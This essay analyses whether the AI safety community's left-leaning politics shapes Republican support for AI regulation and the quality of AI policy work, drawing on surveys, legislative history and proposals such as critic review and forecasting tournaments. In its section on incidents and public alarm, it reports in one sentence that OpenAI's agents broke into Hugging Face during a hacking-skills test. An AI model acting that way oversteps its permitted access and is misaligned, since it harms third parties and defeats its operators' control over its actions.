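Republican local officials already supported AI regulation less than Democratic ones did in 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

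The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. The rise among Republicans is too large to be a sampling accident, because the margin of error on the rise would be about 11 points even if each survey included only 150 Republicans. The narrowing of the gap is less certain, because its margin of error would be about 14 points with 150 people from each party in each survey.

Democrats and Republicans in the survey expected similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats wanted the government to do more about the harms, including by raising corporate taxes and strengthening the safety net. Republicans would probably have expected less harm if they had dismissed the warnings because of who was giving them, so their reluctance to support intervention looks more like ordinary doubt about government. However, the survey mostly covered harms such as surveillance, misinformation and lost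 jobs. Republicans may respond differently to warnings about extinction, which they are more likely to associate with effective altruism.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in December 2025 to choose between pairs of imaginary AI rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if it put safety ahead of innovation. Left-right ideology predicted neither their choices nor their general support for regulation. But only 2,012 respondents were American. If American liberals and conservatives differed by ten points and people elsewhere didn't differ at all, the gap across the whole sample would be about 1.4 points, which the researchers could easily miss.

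Public reactions also depend on the kind of rule. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how companies should adjust what AI systems produce. Accuracy and safety had strong support in both countries. There was less support for correcting bias and for having AI portray society as it ought to be. Support for that last goal depended more on ideology in the United States than in Germany. The study concerned the content of AI output, not the control of dangerous models, but it suggests that a safety group could come to be seen as partisan because of the other causes it takes up, even if nobody looked into its members' politics.

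Polls from September 2026 show widespread alarm about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The pollster David Shor, quoted on thezvi, found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after his questions reminded people of the risk from China.

None of these studies varied who was asking for the rules, so they can't show whether the messenger's politics matter. A suitable experiment would show Republicans the same proposal, attributed to a former Biden official, a conservative organization or nobody. If support started at the 68% Hatz and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 360 Republicans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop, and about 1,400 for a five-point drop.

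### What Republicans have done

Without such an experiment, the next best evidence is what Republicans in office have done about AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium. The vote shows that nearly every Republican senator could take the same side as AI safety groups, but it came three months before Sacks's accusation, so it can't show what effect the later attacks had. Senators also had other reasons to oppose the moratorium, such as states' rights, and some may have abandoned it only once it was clearly going to fail.

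The White House kept trying to curb state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

The best evidence on whether opponents object to AI safety rules or to the people who advocate them comes from Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that developers of the largest AI models publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). If the administration had objected mainly to the politics of AI safety advocates, a Republican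 sponsor in a Republican state should have softened its opposition. It seems to have objected to the rules themselves, unless officials thought Fiefia was acting for someone else.

In June, after sponsoring an AI safety bill, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Those voters may have cared more about other subjects, but the bill evidently hadn't made him unacceptable to them.

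In Congress, a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". That was probably about as much as safety advocates could have expected from a Republican co-author. But the bill would also bar states from imposing similar new duties on developers. The technology industry wanted that restriction, so Republican support may have been part of a trade.

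On 29 September, about two weeks after the Department of War's post, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic's reputation didn't exclude it from the accord, but a company with one of the strongest AI models has bargaining power that an advocacy group lacks. An administration that opposes regulation would also prefer a voluntary agreement, so the accord is poor evidence that safety groups had persuaded the administration.

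### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It has more than two dozen members, and one of its three leaders is a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

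Cooperation on the FRONTIER Act is in more doubt. Trahan has rewritten it so that stricter state laws would survive, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Before the new Congress meets on 3 January, House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer that Obernolte co-wrote, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The two sides disagree about how much power to leave to the states, and would do so whatever the politics of AI safety experts.

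Many of the strictest proposals come from the left. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes seven plans by different lawmakers for making the most advanced models safe, of which only the FRONTIER Act has a Republican author. The others include a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban the release of superintelligent AI. The overview concentrates on the incoming majority's plans, so it probably understates Republican interest. It does mention a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

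A partisan reputation could still hurt AI safety advocates under a Democratic Congress. Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of an AI law, it would still take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's senators. If a partisan reputation put off a modest number of Republicans, a strict law could fail to survive a veto.

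### Incidents and public alarm

Republican support may have grown for reasons unrelated to how politicians regard AI safety groups. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to the post on thezvi, these events turned politicians' attention to the risks. Shor says AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of September as in the previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

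Nate Soares, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington to meet one representative, at least six members of Congress came by with urgent questions. Neither his views nor his colleagues' had changed much, so a change in the community's politics can't explain his new access. But the visitors may have been mostly Democrats, since thezvi writes that Democrats especially were rushing for meetings.

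Voters also have practical complaints about AI. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Much of this concern is about electricity bills, water and land, which have little to do with the AI safety community's main arguments. A Republican who votes for AI rules may therefore be responding to constituents rather than to the AI safety community.

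These pressures make it hard to tell whether the attacks had any effect. If incidents and public alarm had raised Republican support for some rule by 15 points while the community's reputation lowered it by 5, an observer would see only a 10-point rise. Growing support is therefore compatible with a harmful reputation, though it suggests that any harm has been smaller than the effect of events.

The White House's opposition also has other explanations. Forlini attributes it to fears of falling behind China and of a stock market decline. Sacks gives similar reasons, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. He would presumably make the same argument if AI safety groups were entirely Republican, though he might then be less inclined to call them part of a plot.

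### Which findings on trust and uptake carry over

The experiments on political conduct probably show the direction of the effect on trust in AI safety, too. Nature's endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal, and an AI expert who publicly compares the president to a feudal warlord would probably get a similar reaction from the president's supporters. The effect may be smaller for a company or a campaign group, because people expect less neutrality from these organizations than from a scientific journal, so they have less trust to lose.

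People can lose trust in a source and still believe what it says. The endorsement of Biden did not change people's belief in the scientific consensus on climate change, and fear of AI seems to have grown while officials were attacking effective altruism. Adelstein said in November 2025 that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers that worry billionaires. Ten months later, a majority also feared for humanity's survival. Many of them may never have heard of effective altruism, or may dislike it but agree with its warnings.

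The evidence on the effect of political composition alone is thin, and it is harder to apply to a community whose politics most people don't know. Officials are now telling the public about AI safety experts' politics, but always together with accusations about money and motives. Even if Republicans did come to distrust these experts, nobody could tell whether they were reacting to the experts' politics or to the accusations. What party leaders say about a community may matter more than the facts about it, since the party with more trust in federal agencies switched when the presidency changed parties.

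The finding that Republicans cite less research than Democrats applies least well to AI safety. It comes from decades of committee documents on established subjects, while AI safety experts often influence policy through private meetings and drafting bills, which leave no citations. Republicans' positions on AI are also less settled than those on climate change or abortion. The president's advisers and Republican state legislators have openly disagreed about AI.

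The preference of right-leaning think tanks for sources without a clear ideology may be a better guide, and it suggests that a reputation for neutrality helps an AI policy group that wants to reach both parties. Humans First has instead become openly conservative. Whether other groups should recruit more conservatives is a separate question, because new members might improve a group's work without changing its reputation. If Republicans came to trust Humans First more under Kremer, that would be some evidence that the messenger's politics matter, although the group has also changed its message.

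## AI safety policy: whether shared politics leave questions unasked

Hiring conservatives would improve AI policy research only if the field's shared politics were making it worse. In the academic cases, the harm depended heavily on the subject. AI policy covers subjects as different as predicting what the next models can do and deciding who may build them, so the risk of harm should vary by subject there too.

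### When shared politics should do lasting harm

The academic cases suggest three conditions for lasting harm. First, one side's values or interests must favour a particular answer to the question. Jelveh and colleagues found a link between economists' politics and their estimates on subjects like the minimum wage, but none on less political subjects. Second, the reviewers must share the authors' politics, in which case Duarte and colleagues expect peer review to offer much less protection. Third, the error must take a long time to come to light. Social psychologists called stereotypes inaccurate for more than 40 years before anyone checked rigorously, whereas the hope of lasting immunity to the coronavirus ended soon, when new variants appeared.

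A simple model shows how the conditions combine. Let e be the chance that shared politics leads a team into an error, m the chance that reviewers miss it, and c the chance that events expose it in any given year. The chance that the error exists and survives for t years is

e × m × (1 − c)^t

Suppose e is 30% and m is 80%. The result after five years is less than 1% if events have a 50% chance of exposing the error each year, and about 19% if they have a 5% chance. Because the terms multiply, a low risk of making the error, a good reviewer or quick correction can each remove most of the danger.

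The table applies the conditions to four questions in AI policy. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Question | Partisan answer? | Do reviewers share it? | Speed of correction | Risk from shared politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will AI models be able to do? | Hardly | Doesn't arise | Months to a few years | Low |
| Should developers need a licence? | Yes | Probably | Very slow | High |
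| Should states or Congress make the rules? | Yes, but it shifts | Partly | Moderate | Medium |
| How should the US compete with China? | Unclear | Partly | Slow | Medium, with other risks |

Neither party has much reason to want a model to pass a coding test by a certain date. *Predicting progress* reports on a three-year forecasting tournament with 520 participants, in which political ideology apparently did little to distinguish accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. Those forecasts concerned global trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels, which are more political than coding tests.

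Events can also quickly show which forecasts are wrong if people state their forecasts precisely. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and forecasters who miss can say that the event almost happened or is still on its way. Numerical forecasts leave less room for such excuses. Suppose one camp gives a 70% chance to each of a set of independent predictions, and another gives 50%. If the first camp is right, about 47 predictions are enough for an 80% chance of showing that the second is wrong. That many predictions about AI capabilities could plausibly resolve in a year or two.

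Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller says that most AI safety experts put the chance that superintelligent AI dooms humanity at 20% or more, and that people who know more about AI tend to give higher estimates. But people who fear AI are more likely to become AI safety experts, so the pattern doesn't show that knowledge causes the fear. Miller is a conservative who draws the same conclusion as his liberal colleagues, so if they are all wrong, their party affiliations aren't the reason.

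Licensing would require developers to get the government's permission before building or releasing the most powerful models. It meets all three conditions. Democratic local officials support AI regulation more than Republican ones do, and an author and three like-minded reviewers may all take for granted that the regulator will be competent and fair. Events would rarely show them they were wrong, because nobody sees the disasters that licensing prevents or the useful companies it stops from forming.

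A team that supports licensing could apply the turnabout test by asking whether it would still want the agency if the president it trusts least appointed the head. The government's attempt to use research grants to change Harvard's hiring suggests that the worry is plausible.

Each party's position on whether states or the federal government should regulate AI depends on who is in power. Republicans have traditionally defended states' rights, but the Trump White House wants to override state AI laws. A left-leaning team might defend those laws now and lose interest in them under a Democratic president. Outsiders would probably notice, because states, technology companies and both parties employ lawyers who work on this question. Differences between state laws also provide some evidence about what works, but the comparison is limited because a developer that changes its models to satisfy California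 will usually sell the same models in Texas.

The conservative position on China is harder to identify. Leicht reports in *The Devil You Know* that the "tech right", Trump's allies from the technology industry, resisted stricter controls on exports to China. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post by AE Studio after Trump's 2024 victory, argues that America should lead in both AI capabilities and safety. Miller told the conservative conference that the two countries were "racing off a cliff" and called for a global ban on developing superintelligence. A policy team that hired two Republicans could therefore get opposite advice on China.

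A team's lack of knowledge about China may be a greater danger than its shared politics. One reader of AE Studio's post replied that the Chinese don't want to race. Another thought that proposals based on what is best for the whole world sound naive in Washington, and recommended studying past security agreements, such as Reagan's arms control deals with the Soviet Union. Governments keep much of the relevant evidence secret, and a mistake about their intentions can go uncorrected for years. A China specialist from either party would probably help more than another generalist from the party the team lacks.

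### Four alleged omissions

Some critics, mostly on the right, say AI safety researchers ignore the abuse of regulatory power, the burden on small firms, and religious and family concerns. Critics on the left say the researchers neglect labour and discrimination. Published AI safety work covers all of these concerns to some extent.

Researchers have given serious attention to the abuse of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments could influence AI development through the supply of chips, and warns that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and centralise power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, possibly including a head of state, could use AI to seize power. Abuse can also be less dramatic than a coup. An agency might, for example, quietly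 delay a licence for a company whose owner had criticised the president. A licensing proposal that does not address deadlines, appeals or limits on the regulator's discretion leaves room for this kind of abuse, even if its authors worry about tyranny in general.

The accusation is mostly wrong about small firms. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The later SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest developers.

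Such thresholds can still burden small firms later. Suppose a law covers any model that needs at least as much computing as $100 million buys today, and the price of computing halves every year. In three years that amount would cost $12.5 million, so the law would reach much smaller companies. A threshold in dollars avoids this but would exempt an equally dangerous model that cost less. Start-ups that build products on a large developer's model may also pay indirectly for that developer's compliance. A team could miss these costs if nobody on it has run a small business, but a Democrat who has run one would see them.

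Religious and family concerns are the most plausible omission of the four. In his talk, Miller argued that even a superintelligence that spared humanity would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. For example, people might prefer AI partners to human ones, and AI tutors might teach children the values of secular, left-wing San Francisco. The prediction about marriage is speculative, but whose values an AI tutor should teach is a good question, and people who agree with what the tutor teaches are less likely to ask it.

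Duarte and colleagues criticise a similar case in social psychology, a 2007 study that counted it as unethical for a worker to put the company's well-being ahead of unspecified environmental harm. The researchers who ran the study had built their own values into its definition of ethics. Researchers who test whether an AI model behaves ethically could easily do the same.

Some people in the field have addressed even this topic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has run a project on how traditional religions view AI's future. Religious leaders have also taken up the subject. Miller quotes Pope Leo XIV's warning that AI poses new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

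Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the complaint about labour and discrimination, arguing that the people whom AI already affects most have the least voice in the field. Its examples include graduates struggling to find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and poorly paid content moderators in Nairobi. It also quotes the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which says the dominant AI safety discourse often favours "abstract future scenarios" over present harms.

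But the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both bias and the labour market. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies as AI replaces their labour, because governments and companies would no longer need them. So the complaint is about how much priority these topics get. A researcher who expects AI to threaten everyone's life will spend less time on hiring discrimination, whatever their politics.

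The left complains that the AI safety field pays too little attention to labour unions and the victims of biased software. A shortage of conservatives doesn't easily explain this, and recruiting Republicans wouldn't obviously change it. Most people in the community lean left, yet a former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil".

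According to Transformer, Leicht worries that a popular movement addressing everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction risk. Alex McCoy, who led outreach to the left at Humans First, replied that organised groups will shape whatever Congress passes, and that the AI safety community's concerns will be left out if it avoids politics. They disagree mainly about political strategy. A research team could study labour more seriously without joining a broader campaign.

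### Whether party is the main source of sameness

The community's members also share funders, a philosophical movement, technical training and a home region. Transformer reports that in a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, the main complaints were that the field relied on overly theoretical arguments and was too insular. One expert, Daniel Filan, compared the close ties between AI safety and AI companies to the three biggest oil companies all having been founded by people worried about climate change. These complaints would apply equally to a community of Republicans. The experts' silence about party proves little, though, because 17 people may easily miss a political blind spot that they share.

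Technical training doesn't explain the leftward lean very well. Duarte and colleagues cite surveys that found about as many conservatives as liberals in some fields, including computer science and engineering. Effective altruism and the San Francisco Bay Area are more likely sources. This matters for recruitment because a conservative engineer who came to AI safety through the same Berkeley friends and blogs might vote differently but share most of the same assumptions.

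Shared funders matter even on subjects with no partisan answer. An organisation that depends on one donor has little reason to ask whether that donor's strategy is wrong, and its reviewers may depend on the same donor. These other kinds of sameness probably matter more than party for forecasts and for the neglect of labour, but party probably matters at least as much for licensing, since much of the disagreement there is about how far to trust government.

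This argument rests on evidence from other fields. To test it directly, researchers could give the same policy question to politically mixed and one-sided AI policy teams and have outside experts score their reports without knowing who wrote them. If mixing improved the scores by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, the study would need about 63 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. The mixed teams would need at least 63 conservatives in total. In the 2024 survey of technical alignment researchers, four of about 125 were conservative, and at that rate it would take nearly 2,000 researchers to find 63. The study would have to recruit conservatives from outside the field, who would also differ from the other participants in experience.

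### Outreach and hiring

AE Studio pitched its ideas to Republican lawmakers before the 2024 election. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, the company says it met congressional staff, representatives of the House AI task force and think tank researchers. It explained how little anyone understands about how AI models work inside, and raised Chinese theft of American technology. Its listeners became more interested once they understood the technology, and some began to suggest policies themselves. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account, and the company admits in a footnote that it does exactly the kind of neglected research it asked lawmakers to fund.

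Outreach can also change the message in ways that allies dislike. Kaj Sotala, who supported working with conservatives, commented on Miller's post that the talk demonised much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed rationalists, a group that overlaps heavily with that community, among the people who worship a coming superintelligence. Miller replied that regulation and treaties aren't enough, and that society must morally stigmatise anyone involved in building such systems. He also thinks AI companies often use technical safety work as cover. This message may be effective with his audience, but if it persuades conservatives to distrust AI safety researchers, they will be less likely to use the researchers' work.

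Neither example is much evidence about the quality of research, because a good speech to conservatives doesn't add a critic to a policy team, though hiring conservatives might. Pacific Standard's *Is a Liberal Bias Hurting Social Psychology?* reports that Duarte and his co-authors wanted professional societies to add politics to their anti-discrimination statements, study how members experience the climate, and explicitly recruit conservative scholars. The main society's executive committee discussed ideological diversity briefly at a board meeting, but its president had no time for a full discussion in the following months.

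A small AI policy group can act faster than a professional society, but it can also more easily turn a new colleague into a token. If one of six researchers is a Republican, the others may expect her to speak for all Republicans, even though Republicans disagree about China and state laws. She may also feel unwelcome. According to Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, many people in AI safety considered Trump's 2024 victory a disaster and thought of Republicans as "anti AI safety".

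Advertising for conservatives also gives applicants a reason to pretend to be conservative. AE Studio wants "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to talk to lawmakers, and warns against faking allegiance. An employer can't verify sincerity without questioning people about their beliefs, which would be intrusive and in some places illegal. One of Duarte's co-authors favours a "don't-ask-don't-tell" policy, in which scholars judge work on its merits. A sensible compromise would be to advertise in places that conservatives read, stop making jokes about conservative voters, and hire for relevant experience, such as work in a Republican governor's office or a small technology firm. The group would probably hire fewer conservatives this way than with a quota, but it would choose them for their knowledge.

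### Strict non-partisanship

AI safety advocates can't avoid politics altogether, since they want laws and treaties, but *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that their organisations should take no position on any other political subject. In its example, an astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then posts prolifically about zoning reform between television interviews. Her audience would start to doubt her warning. The essay also recommends that people keep their other causes more private the more public their role is, and that the movement deliberately cultivate supporters in both parties.

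The essay uses climate change as a warning, because it became partisan even though everyone should want a habitable planet. It blames fossil fuel companies for deliberately portraying the issue as left-wing, and activists for helping them by commenting on every other cause. One reader thought this was oversimplified, because many right-wing movements have environmental aims, and predicted that AI safety would instead divide nationalists from internationalists. Another thought courting the right was a mistake, because people concerned about AI safety would have been more suspicious of AI companies' commercial motives if they had joined the left.

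The proposed rule on endorsements also has a large exception. Organisations would endorse nobody, "except for perhaps AI-safety-related ones". But Nature's endorsement of Biden was also largely about the journal's own subject, and it still reduced trust in the journal. A group that wants to protect its reputation would do better to drop the exception.

Even if researchers never mentioned politics in public, this would mainly help with trust. They could still share an assumption about regulators, and their silence might make that assumption harder for outsiders to notice. A group could reasonably want both non-partisanship and a wider range of reviewers, since they address different problems.

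### Critics and joint tests

An AI policy group could also send its drafts to people who are likely to disagree. A lawyer who opposes licensing, a small developer and a labour economist could each look for different mistakes without having to join the group. Duarte and colleagues cite evidence that people are much better at finding flaws in other people's arguments than in their own, especially arguments they disagree with. The group would also have better reason to believe in a proposal that survived this criticism.

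Asking critics to review drafts probably achieves more for the effort than the other remedies, but it is easy to do badly. Authors may choose polite critics or ignore what they say. Paying reviewers and publishing their objections with the authors' replies would make this less likely. Critics from industry also have a financial interest in weak rules, and some may leak a draft or use it to organise opposition. Payment and publication wouldn't remove that conflict of interest, but readers could see it.

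Adversarial collaboration suits disputes that evidence can settle. Researchers quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) argue that tournaments encourage opponents to turn their beliefs into probabilities, score their forecasts and converge as the facts come in. Before a state AI law takes effect, its supporters and opponents could forecast how many developers will report incidents, what compliance will cost a firm with 20 employees, and how many companies will leave the state. If the supporters expected a cost of $10,000 and the opponents $500,000, at least one side would soon have to explain why its forecast was so far off.

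People who agreed on the law's cost could still disagree about whether it was worth it, because that also depends on how much they fear a catastrophe and how far they trust the state. A joint test can therefore settle some of the facts about licensing, but people who distrust regulators still need a chance to challenge the draft.
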